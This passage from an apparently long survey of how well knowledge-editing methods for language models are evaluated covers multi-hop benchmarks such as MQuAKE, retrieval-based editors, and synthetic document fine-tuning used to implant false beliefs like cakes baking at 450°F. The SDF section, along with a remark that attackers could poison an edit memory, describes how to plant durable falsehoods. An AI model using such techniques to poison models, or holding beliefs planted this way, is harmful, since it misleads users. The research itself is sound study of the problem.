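Recent facts avoid many of these difficulties because their consequences are already known. Hase and colleagues recommend using events that happened after a model's training data ends, though they wonder whether these are representative of older facts that a model has misunderstood. On the recent part of RippleEdits, which comes close to this, ROME, MEMIT and MEND score only 15 to 29 per cent on logical generalization and 24 to 54 per cent on Compositionality I. With the fact in the prompt, LLaMA scores 59.6 and 74.8 per cent. Absurd edits can't explain the weight editors' failures here, although some of the hand-written rules may still be too strict.

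Invented subjects also avoid this problem, because the model has no earlier information about them for an edit to contradict. Liu and colleagues use them in a dataset called Controlled RippleEdit. One edit introduces Adam Jacobson, who was born in the US, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model then has to name the currency of the country where he was born. A separate question tests whether it can recall the currency of the US, the other fact it needs. The edit gives no reason for that currency to change, so the expected answer is not in dispute.

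On this cleaner test, PropMEND correctly answered 64.0 per cent of questions about entities and relations from its training, but only 17.7 per cent in the hardest setting, where both were new. It still did better than the other editors in that setting. Much of what it had learned evidently applied to particular kinds of question rather than to using new facts in general.

Likely consequences, such as Messi's new home, need a score that allows for degrees. One option is to compare the model with its own earlier beliefs. If A is the edited fact and B a possible consequence, a Bayesian reasoner who becomes certain of A should end up with

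$$P_{\text{after}}(B) = P_{\text{before}}(B \mid A)$$

A tester could estimate the right-hand side by asking the unedited model about B with A in the prompt. If it assigns an 80 per cent probability to a player who joins Inter Miami living in the US, the edited model should give about the same figure for Messi. This method takes the model's background beliefs into account, and nobody has to decide the correct answer about where Messi lives. But it tests only consistency, so a model with unreasonable beliefs about footballers could still get a perfect score. The prompt would also have to make clear whether A is a report or a supposition, because the answer about B can depend on which it is.

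## Can the model combine the edited fact with others? Multi-hop questions

Suppose one edit makes the American music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India, and another makes Taloga, a small town in Oklahoma, the capital of India. A model that can use both facts should say that the capital of Pearlman's country is Taloga. Getting there means following a chain in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next:

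(Lou Pearlman, citizenship, India) → (India, capital, Taloga)

The question names only Pearlman, so the model has to supply the bridge, India. RippleEdits includes two-hop questions among its six criteria. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) consists entirely of multi-hop questions, with chains of two to four facts.

### What a record contains

Each MQuAKE record has one or more edits, three wordings of the same question, the old and new answers, and the chain of facts before and after the edits. One record asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters:

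| Fact | Before | After | Edited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt | yes |
| Employer of the creator | Pixar | University of Glasgow | no |
| Headquarters of the employer | Emeryville | Beijing | yes |

The model has to supply the middle fact from its training, since no edit mentions that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

Zhong and colleagues sampled the chains from Wikidata, using 37 relations and well-known subjects. They kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall each of its facts separately, and applied the same filter to the unedited facts in the new chain. For GPT-J, at least, a wrong answer is therefore unlikely to come from a missing fact. They used GPT-3.5 to write the questions. The counterfactual set, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 records: 4,879 with two hops, 2,535 with three and 1,804 with four. Most experiments use a subset of 3,000.

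A second set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 records based on differences between Wikidata in April 2021 and in April 2023. Most of these differences only concerned classification, such as relabelling the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. Zhong and colleagues therefore kept six relations whose changes usually reflect real events, such as a country's head of government. One edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak, which changes the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PokeMQA*, counted only 96 different edits in the set, so it is less varied than its size suggests. It is also easier in form, since each record has one edit and only two records have four hops.

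### Three scores for one record

Let f* be the edited model and t(s, r) a question about a single fact. Edit-wise success is the share of edits that the model can recall, which is efficacy under another name. Instance-wise accuracy is stricter, since the model has to recall every fact in the new chain C*, edited or not:

$$\text{instance-wise} = \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigwedge_{(s,r,o)\in C^*} f^*(t(s,r)) = o\Big]$$

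Multi-hop accuracy concerns the full question. If Q is the set of three wordings and a* the new answer, then

$$\text{multi-hop} = \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q\in Q} f^*(q) = a^*\Big]$$

The symbol ∧ means "all of these" and ∨ means "at least one of these".

Suppose an edited model gives Pearlman's citizenship as Indian and India's capital as Taloga. It gets full marks on the first two scores. If it then answers "New Delhi" to two wordings of the full question and "Taloga" to the third, it also gets full marks for multi-hop accuracy. A multi-hop accuracy of 7 per cent could therefore mean that the model answered as few as 2.3 per cent of the wordings correctly.

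This generous rule has some merit, because some of the questions are faulty and a model should not lose the point for failing to answer them. One chain leads from watchOS to Apple, its chief executive Tim Cook, the United States and Washington, D.C. One of its three wordings asks in which city the chief executive holds citizenship, which makes no sense.

### Results beside the unedited model

Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J with the facts of one record at a time. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting (CoT). These are the results in per cent, where "real" refers to MQuAKE-T:

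| Editor | Edit-wise | Instance-wise | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, CoT | Multi-hop, real | Multi-hop, real, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

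On the real changes, MEND, ROME and MEMIT each had an edit-wise success rate of at least 99 per cent. On Vicuna-7B, ROME similarly recalled 99.7 per cent of the counterfactual edits, but its multi-hop accuracy was only 6.9 per cent, or 12.1 per cent with CoT. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editors are "hard coding" new facts rather than integrating them with what the model knows.

The first row measures something slightly different from the others, because the unedited model has to give the old answer and the edited models the new one. It still shows that GPT-J often fails to chain facts it can recall, which is consistent with the objection about poor reasoning in unedited models. A fairer target for MEMIT than 100 per cent would be the share of records in which it recalls every fact, multiplied by the unedited model's success rate, which is 0.913 × 40.5, or about 37 per cent. MEMIT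 scored 7.0 per cent. Even the lower target may be a little high, because some of the true answers may have appeared in a single sentence of the training data, whereas no text contains the edited answers, such as that WALL-E's creator worked for an institution in Beijing.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unedited GPT-J gives the new answer 7.7 per cent of the time on an earlier version of the 3,000 records. Many chains end in a continent, a country or a language, so some lucky guesses are to be expected. MEND, ROME and MEMIT score between 7.0 and 8.0 per cent without CoT, about the same as the unedited model.

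With CoT the picture is better than Zhong and colleagues suggest. They write that it "helps slightly", but it raises ROME's score from 7.4 to 19.9. Their own breakdown by length shows where the gain comes from:

| Editor, with CoT | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

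On two-hop questions, ROME comes within about two points of the unedited model. The paper calls the failure "catastrophic", which is accurate for longer chains and for questions the model must answer immediately, but not for a ROME edit when the model can write down one intermediate step. The unedited model does best on four-hop questions, perhaps because long chains more often end in an easily guessed answer. Longer chains can also contain more edits, and ROME's score falls from 23.7 per cent with one edit to 5.0 per cent with four.

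### Why the chain breaks inside the network

A model that answers immediately has to follow the chain in a single pass through its layers, of which GPT-J has 28. Zhang and colleagues traced this process with a technique called LogitLens. A matrix $W_U$ normally turns the model's final internal state into scores for every token. LogitLens applies the same matrix to the state $h_l$ of an earlier layer l:

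$$p_l = \text{softmax}(W_U h_l)$$

If "India" has a high probability at a layer, the state at that layer presumably carries information about India. For two-hop questions, information about the bridge peaked in layers 15 to 17 at the last token of the question, and information about the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When Zhang and colleagues suppressed the bridge in layers 17 to 19, the final answer became less probable. The model therefore seems to find the bridge first and then use it to look up the answer in deeper feed-forward blocks.

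Locate-then-edit methods usually write to shallower layers, where a model looks up subjects named in the text. This suits the edit to Pearlman's citizenship, since the question names him, but not the edit to India's capital, because the model must first infer that the question concerns India. By the time it does, it has already passed the layers that contain "Taloga", and the deeper layers still supply "New Delhi".

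Zhang and colleagues tested this account with PMET, the variant of MEMIT. The edited model answered 64.3 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but 2.9 per cent when it was the second. The unedited model scored 50.6 and 41.7 per cent on the same two groups, presumably judged against the old answers.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, varied the layer directly. They used ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths, in 240 cases where the edited fact was the first hop and 359 where it was the second. Their prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing any steps. "Recalled" is the share of edits that the model could state when they reworded the edit prompt:

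| Edited layer | First hop: recalled | First hop: question correct | Second hop: recalled | Second hop: question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

A first-hop edit works best in an early layer, because a late edit produces the bridge after the model has passed the layers that could have used it. Biran and colleagues earlier named this problem "hopping too late", and He and colleagues use the same term. A second-hop edit works better in a late layer, although the model has much more trouble recalling edits made there. For every 100 second-hop edits it can recall, the model answers about 5 two-hop questions when the edits are at layer 5 and about 36 when they are at layer 20. No single layer suits both positions, and an editor can't know whether a future question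 will use the fact as its first or second hop.

Edits at deeper layers are harder to recall because ROME depends on matching a key for the subject, and rewording the prompt changes that key more at those layers. The keys for the original prompt and a rewording had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5, but only about 0.50 at layer 25.

In a third kind of failure, unrelated to the order of the layers, the model stops at the bridge after a first-hop edit and answers "India" when the question asks for the capital. When He and colleagues barred the bridge as an answer, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121 for edits at layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 for the unedited model. In many of the failed cases, the edited model had apparently worked out the right answer, but the edit had made the bridge so probable that the model gave it instead.

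#### Can an editor write the fact in both places?

He and colleagues tried repeating each edit in several layers. With copies in six layers, accuracy rose to 39.8 per cent for second-hop edits but fell to 23.3 per cent for first-hop edits. The side effects were severe on 100 COUNTERFACT records, where going from one edited layer to six lowered the neighbourhood score from 76.3 to 17.0 and the fluency score from 620.9 to 289.8.

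Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, makes an ordinary edit in shallow layers and a second edit in deeper layers using a two-hop prompt. To make Hartford the capital of Spain, for example, the prompt might be "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Without chain-of-thought prompting, IFMET's multi-hop accuracy on the 3,000 records was 23.0 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for PMET. On records where the edited fact comes late in the chain, IFMET's accuracy was 33.4 per cent, compared with PMET's 6.5 per cent.

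However, the two-hop prompts came from MQuAKE's own facts. If an edit prompt reaches Spain by the same route as the test question, the question is close to a paraphrase of the training prompt, and a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can chain facts in general. Editing deep layers also isn't enough without the two-hop prompt. In a smaller experiment, a second edit in deep layers with an ordinary prompt scored 17.7 per cent, compared with 15.9 for PMET and 28.4 for the full method. This makes sense if the edit has to match the model's state when it reaches Spain indirectly, which may differ from its state when it reads the word "Spain".

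The first-hop results are the best evidence so far that weight edits can do more than produce rote recall. If the only edit makes Pearlman Indian, the capital of his country becomes New Delhi, which the edit doesn't mention. A model that gives this answer has probably combined the new fact with an old one. PMET scored 64.3 per cent and ROME 28.3, a gap probably due to several differences between the tests, but both scores are much higher than the corresponding second-hop scores. Copying would produce the opposite pattern, because the answer to a second-hop question is the edit target itself.

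### MeLLo: storing the edits outside the model

Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem of layers with MeLLo, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and stores every edit as a sentence in an external memory. The model splits the question into subquestions and writes a tentative answer to each. A separate retrieval program finds the stored sentence closest to each subquestion, and the model checks whether that sentence contradicts its tentative answer.

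In their example, the question is "What is the capital city of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse?", and one of the stored edits makes Jared Kushner a Canadian:

| Subquestion | Tentative answer | Retrieved edit | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
| What is his country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
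| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

Each subquestion includes the name of its subject, so the retrieval program can find an edit that the original question doesn't mention. The simpler retrieval method tested on WikiBigEdit, which searched with the whole question, helped little when a question combined two edited facts.

The next table shows multi-hop accuracy as the edits from more records accumulate. The weight editors use CoT:

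| Model and editor | Counterfactual: 1 record | 100 | 3,000 | Real: 1 record | 100 | 1,868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 11.7 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 38.2 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-J, MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, MeLLo | 38.7 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 84.4 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 85.5 |

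MeLLo also gets worse as its memory holds more edits, mainly because the right edit becomes harder to find. With GPT-3.5, retrieval found every edit a question needed in 88.1 per cent of cases when the memory held one record's edits, but in 59.7 per cent when it held the edits from all 3,000 records.

### Is reading a fact comparable with changing the weights?

The comparison is fair for someone who wants up-to-date answers, because only the answers matter to them. But external memory has drawbacks. MeLLo needs several rounds of generation and retrieval for each question, and Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert false facts into the memory. Damage to other answers seems small. In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the group behind WISE) gave GPT-3.5 questions that none of the stored edits affected. Its accuracy was 55.7 per cent without MeLLo and 54.2 per cent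 with it.

MeLLo lets the model read the edited facts without learning them, so it isn't comparable to ROME as a way to give a model new facts. It can serve as a control, because it shows how well the same model reasons when it can read the facts. GPT-J scored 38.9 per cent with MeLLo, almost the same as the 39.5 per cent it scored on the old answers with CoT before any edit. This suggests that GPT-J can chain false facts about as well as true ones, and that the weight edits cause the lower scores of methods like ROME.

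But MeLLo also gives the model help that ROME doesn't, by breaking the question into parts. Gu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by having weight-edited models break questions into subquestions too. They also introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is correct as well. If the new chain runs from $s_1$ through $o_1^*$ and so on to $o_n^*$, the model has to produce exactly that sequence. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B with the edits of one record at a time, with ordinary multi-hop accuracy first and hop-wise accuracy second:

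| Editor | Counterfactual | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 28.2 / 7.3 | 56.5 / 33.9 |
| ROME | 13.1 / 5.4 | 24.9 / 18.0 |
| MEMIT | 15.0 / 6.4 | 30.9 / 24.0 |
| MeLLo | 33.6 / 9.9 | 97.7 / 0.2 |
| PokeMQA | 44.1 / 30.6 | 75.4 / 60.4 |

With the same kind of prompt, fine-tuning scores within six points of MeLLo on counterfactual edits. The gap widens when the edits from 100 records are applied together, with fine-tuning scoring 2.4 per cent, MEMIT 9.4 and MeLLo 20.0.

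PokeMQA, proposed by Gu and colleagues, also stores edits outside the model. It trains two small classifiers to decide whether an edit applies to a subquestion, rather than asking the model to notice contradictions. Its hop-wise accuracy of 30.6 per cent is about four times that of the best weight editor in the table, which is stronger evidence than MeLLo's scores for the advantage of reading edits over changing weights. The comparison isn't pure, though, because PokeMQA also looks up a basic fact about the question's main subject, such as that Messi is a human, to help the model split the question.

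Simply putting the new facts in the prompt doesn't give the same advantage. When Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, it correctly answered 16.1 per cent of the questions with the edits from 100 records and 8.5 per cent with the edits from all 3,000. In-context editing did much better on RippleEdits, where the prompt held a single new fact. With a long list, the model first has to pick out the relevant facts.

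### Right answers reached by wrong steps

MeLLo's results on the real changes show why Gu and colleagues wanted a stricter score. With LLaMA-2, MeLLo gave the right final answer for 97.7 per cent of records, but the right sequence of steps (hop-wise accuracy) for only about 0.2 per cent. Gu and colleagues found that it solved most of these questions by shortcuts, and point out that its final-answer score was higher than with GPT-3.5, a more capable model. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo got 88.1 per cent of final answers right and had a hop-wise accuracy of 52.8 per cent.

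A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly using wrong intermediate facts, because different chains of facts often lead to the same answer. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked which continent Messi's football club is in. It uses one outdated fact and one invented fact but still gives the expected answer, Europe.

Hop-wise accuracy can be too strict. A model that leaves a step unwritten, or correctly merges two steps, gets no credit because its sequence doesn't match. Some of MeLLo's 97.7 per cent may be answers like these, so the 0.2 doesn't show that all the others were guesses. Hop-wise accuracy also can't assess a model that answers without writing out its steps. Still, the hop-wise results cast doubt on MeLLo as a control. On the counterfactual records, fewer than a third of its correct answers with LLaMA-2 came with the right steps, and the 38.9 per cent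 it scored with GPT-J may also include many answers reached by shortcuts.

### A third of the answers were wrong

A more basic fault in the original 3,000 records was that edits from different records could contradict one another when a test applied many at once. If one record changes India's capital to Taloga while another has "New Delhi" as its expected answer, a model that follows every edit will get the second record wrong. Wang and colleagues found that such conflicts made the expected answers wrong in 998 of the records.

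They removed these records to make a cleaner set, MQuAKE-2002. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues also replaced their own subset in September 2024, after Henry Zhong of Rice University pointed out an evaluation problem. The new subset still has 3,000 records, but each combination of subject and relation has only one object after all the edits are applied. Their reported results for GPT-J, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 come from this corrected subset. The problem never affected tests with one record at a time, because no other record's edits were present.

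Wang and colleagues tested several methods on the old and cleaned sets, with all edits in place. They scored only the first wording of each question, which is stricter than the original rule:

| Model and editor | Original 3,000 | MQuAKE-2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MEND | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MEMIT | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MeLLo | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, DeepEdit | 11.2 | 12.9 |
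| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3.5, DeepEdit | 38.0 | 53.7 |

The weight editors' scores hardly change when the errors are removed, so the errors did not cause their failure. The errors mostly hid how well the better methods worked, since an editor that followed every edit perfectly could have scored only about 67 per cent on the original set. DeepEdit with GPT-3.5 gained almost 16 points from the cleaning. Its scores imply that it got about 1,075 of the 2,002 sound records right but only about 65 of the 998 broken ones, although this is a rough estimate because the cleaned set also leaves fewer edits to search through.

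DeepEdit has the model write one reasoning step at a time and retrieves stored edits similar to that step. It then selects a step that doesn't repeat an earlier one, follows from the previous step, is consistent with the edits and is relevant to the question. If a stored edit passes these checks, DeepEdit chooses it over the model's own step.

This preference matters on MQuAKE-Hard, a set of 429 records that Wang and colleagues chose because all four facts in each chain are edited. With GPT-3.5 and all edits in place, DeepEdit scored 48.0 per cent and MeLLo 1.6 per cent. The set is hard for a method that has to detect each contradiction, but it may suit one that prioritises stored facts, because the memory holds the whole chain and the model doesn't have to supply any facts itself.

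### The best scores on the cleaned set

CHECK, from *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (Simon and Ewetz, 2025), has the highest MQuAKE-2002 scores reported here. It is modelled on the way a compiler checks a program. The language model turns the question into a list of relations, and CHECK tests whether their types (person, place or thing) fit together. "Born in", for example, takes a person and gives a place, so the next relation has to accept a place. If the types don't match, CHECK reorders the list or prompts the model for a new one.

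Simon and Ewetz report both the share of records with at least one correct answer out of three and the share of all questions answered correctly. These are the results for Vicuna-7B on MQuAKE-2002:

| Editor | At least one of three | Each question |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| DeepEdit | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| PokeMQA | 40.5 | 25.7 |
| CHECK | 63.7 | 42.0 |

The generous rule adds 22 points to CHECK's score. Its 63.7 per cent is not directly comparable with the 53.7 that Wang and colleagues report for DeepEdit, because the two scores come from different rules and different models. On MQuAKE-Hard, CHECK with Vicuna scored 48.7 per cent by the generous rule and 29.7 by the stricter one. On the real changes, it scored 81.6 and 55.8 respectively.

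CHECK's success is weak evidence that the language model can combine facts. A program looks for a matching edit for each relation in the list, in order, and passes the edit's object on to the next step. It queries the model only when it finds no match. For the Pearlman question, the model would have to extract "citizenship" and "capital" in the right order, but the program would supply both "India" and "Taloga". This design is sensible for a question-answering system, but it means the program does the chaining that MQuAKE was meant to test in the model.

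## Facts taught through text, and tests of how deeply they are believed

ZsRE, COUNTERFACT and MQuAKE all express an edit as a triple whose object is a word or a short name, but knowledge seldom comes in that form. A biography of Rishi Sunak, for example, gives his birth date and nationality along with the fact that he became prime minister. Some questions, such as what Charles Strachey contributed to British politics and law, have no short answer. Unlike a triple, a passage can also explain when and why a change happened, as with the Space Needle's fictional move to Paris.

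### AKEW: the same edit as a triple and as a text

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, give editors the same change in three forms. For the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, these are:

| Form | What the editor receives |
|---|---|
| Triple | (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak) |
| Text | The opening summary of Sunak's Wikipedia page |
| Extracted triples | (Rishi Sunak, was born on, 12 May 1980), (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom) and others that ChatGPT found in the text |

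One item from WikiUpdate, a set of real changes since April 2021, always uses the question "Who is the head of government of United Kingdom?" The score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object. ChatGPT wrote a Wikipedia-style paragraph about each false fact in COUNTERFACT and MQuAKE, such as the claim that Iveco produced the iPhone 5.

These are some of GPT-J's results, in per cent. ROME and MEMIT accept only triples, so they have no score for the text.

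| Editor | COUNTERFACT: triple | Text | Extracted triples | WikiUpdate: triple | Text | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| IKE (in the prompt) | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

Only in-context editing works well with the text. Wu and colleagues examined 100 of MEMIT's failures on COUNTERFACT's extracted triples and attributed 22 per cent of them to the extraction. The model gave an irrelevant answer in 59 per cent and the old answer in 19 per cent. They suggest that editing methods have difficulty inserting several related facts at once.

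The even lower scores on WikiUpdate may have a second cause. The summary is about Sunak, whereas the question starts from the United Kingdom. ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so it could insert every triple about Sunak and still fail this question. The COUNTERFACT paragraphs are presumably about the subject of the question, and scores drop steeply on them too, so the direction of the edit can't explain the whole failure.

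### UnKEBench: reciting a passage and answering questions about it

AKEW changes what the editor receives, but the expected answer is still short. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnKEBench, which also makes the edit target a whole passage. One of its 1,000 false passages describes George Rankin as a politician who served two terms on a city council, won election as a state representative and campaigns for environmental protection and social justice. The edit prompt is "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and the edited model should respond with the passage.

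The tester asks this question and a paraphrase, then compares the output with the passage by shared words and by the similarity of their embeddings. Short sub-questions test the details, such as how long Rankin has been in politics (over a decade). These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Editor | Similarity, original question | Similarity, paraphrase | Sub-questions |
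|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 11.6 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| ROME | 76.5 | 74.3 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 75.9 | 74.5 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 88.1 | 84.6 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 99.6 | 93.1 | 42.5 |
| Passage in the prompt | 86.8 | 85.2 | 94.6 |

UnKE, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, makes the model recite the passage almost word for word, but it scores only 42.5 on questions whose answers are in that passage. This is again rote recall, now of a paragraph instead of a word. The method may encourage it, because UnKE changes a layer so that the model's state at the last token of the edit question leads it to produce the passage, while a sub-question produces a different state.

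The similarity score can evidently also be high for text that is on the right topic but wrong in its details. According to the passage about Strachey, he was in Parliament from 1868 to 1874, but after a ROME edit the model credited him with a key role in the Reform Act of 1832. The sub-questions are therefore more informative. Deng and colleagues call putting the passage in the prompt a form of "cheating", since it turns the test into reading comprehension. But this method's score of 94.6 is a useful control for the model's ability to answer the questions.

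In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) call plain fine-tuning's poor performance here abnormal. They identified four factors that may affect it, and their improved version of fine-tuning beat the specialised editors. Its average lead grew from 6.78 to 10.80 per cent as they edited more passages at once. Deng and colleagues had found LoRA unstable at their toolkit's default learning rate, so the settings matter.

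*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) still uses UnKEBench and scores outputs with BERTScore and ROUGE, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. These scores are hard to interpret without a separate check of the facts.

### Training on thousands of invented documents

A model trained on a single passage that states a fact may memorize the passage without learning the fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead trains the model on many different texts, all written as if the fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant facts, including the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

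The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, then criticises and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict the next token, much as in its original training, with no edit prompt or edit target.

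Writing the documents costs about $80 per fact, so covering the half a million changes in WikiBigEdit would cost about $40 million. This makes SDF a poor fit for routine updates. The main question about the method is whether it can make a model believe something.

SDF can also make a model bring up the fact where it doesn't belong. One model learned a false account of how regulators approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It then mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduces this, and so does starting each document with a fixed tag that is excluded from the training loss. The model then learns to raise the subject mainly after the tag. Even then, it mentions the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

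### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Like Hase and colleagues in 2021, they draw on Dennett's account of belief. They measure three properties:

- **Generality** is use of the fact in tasks that concern it only indirectly. The model might write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a bakery kitchen or make a rough numerical estimate.
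- **Robustness** is stability under challenge. The tester tells the model to scrutinise its beliefs, asks it to find errors in a text that states the fact, or has a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal representation** is the degree to which the model's internal states for the implanted fact resemble those for true statements.

For the first two, Claude 4 Sonnet judges whether each answer fits the false fact or the true one and skips ambiguous answers. The score is therefore

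$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

If 30 of 100 answers fit the false fact, 10 fit the true one and 60 fit neither clearly, the score is 75 per cent. So a high generality score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the fact often.

The main experiments implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. The facts fall into four groups:

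| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions the model receives before the conversation) for each fact and kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit and turned each clause of the description into a separate edit.

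### A question about bakery ovens

One of the generality questions asks the model to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. It doesn't mention baking temperatures. If the edit has only linked "cake" to "450°F", repeating that link won't help, because the answer is a sum of money. A model that holds the belief could reason that bakeries run their ovens hotter, that hotter ovens wear out sooner and that the budget must be larger. If a $14,000 oven lasts seven years rather than ten, replacing it costs $2,000 a year rather than $1,400.

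The published answers to another question show how hard this is to judge. The implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The question was how much tuition revenue graduate programmes combining psychology and quantitative finance bring in. The answer from the model trained with SDF included the Fibonacci effect, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that had improved its predictions by 23 per cent, all from the original description. The model then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and $64,350 in fees. Its answer used the fact to explain the programmes' popularity, but the model didn't derive any of these figures from it.

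A judge could easily count this answer as consistent with the false fact, although much of it is recitation. Unlike the model edited with AlphaEdit, this model recognised that the fact was relevant to a question that never mentioned it. Recognising this is more than the older tests require, but less than using the fact in the calculation. A stricter test would compare the final estimates of many edited and unedited models to see whether they differ in the direction the fact implies.

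### What survived a challenge

Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, except with the egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. SDF was more robust than prompting. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, and one of the false facts was that they passed it. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52 to 48 per cent. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both answered that it had failed.

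This comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because a prompted model can find the suspicious claim in its context and disregard it, while an SDF model has no such text in its context. The difference still matters to anyone who wants the fact to last.

Reasoning for longer didn't help the models detect the falsehoods. With six facts implanted in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on its answers. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. In one answer it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may not teach models to question what they firmly believe.

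A sensible believer changes their mind when the evidence is good, however, so stubbornness is an imperfect measure of belief. In another test, many of the SDF models abandoned the implanted fact when given web search results that contradicted it. But the unedited model also adopted the false facts when search results supported them. The two effects were about equally strong for most kinds of fact, so by this measure implanted facts are about as stable as ordinary knowledge.

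The egregious facts were the hardest to teach. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction).

Another result suggests that these models weren't just pretending to believe the facts. The researchers trained a model on chats in which they told it that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction, the model stopped giving the false answers. By contrast, labelling the documents as false and synthetic reduced belief only in the egregious facts. This is worrying because it means that a model can come to believe a claim even when the text containing it is labelled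 as false.

### Does a probe detect belief or familiarity?

The third measure uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. If h is the state at the last token of a statement, the probe calculates

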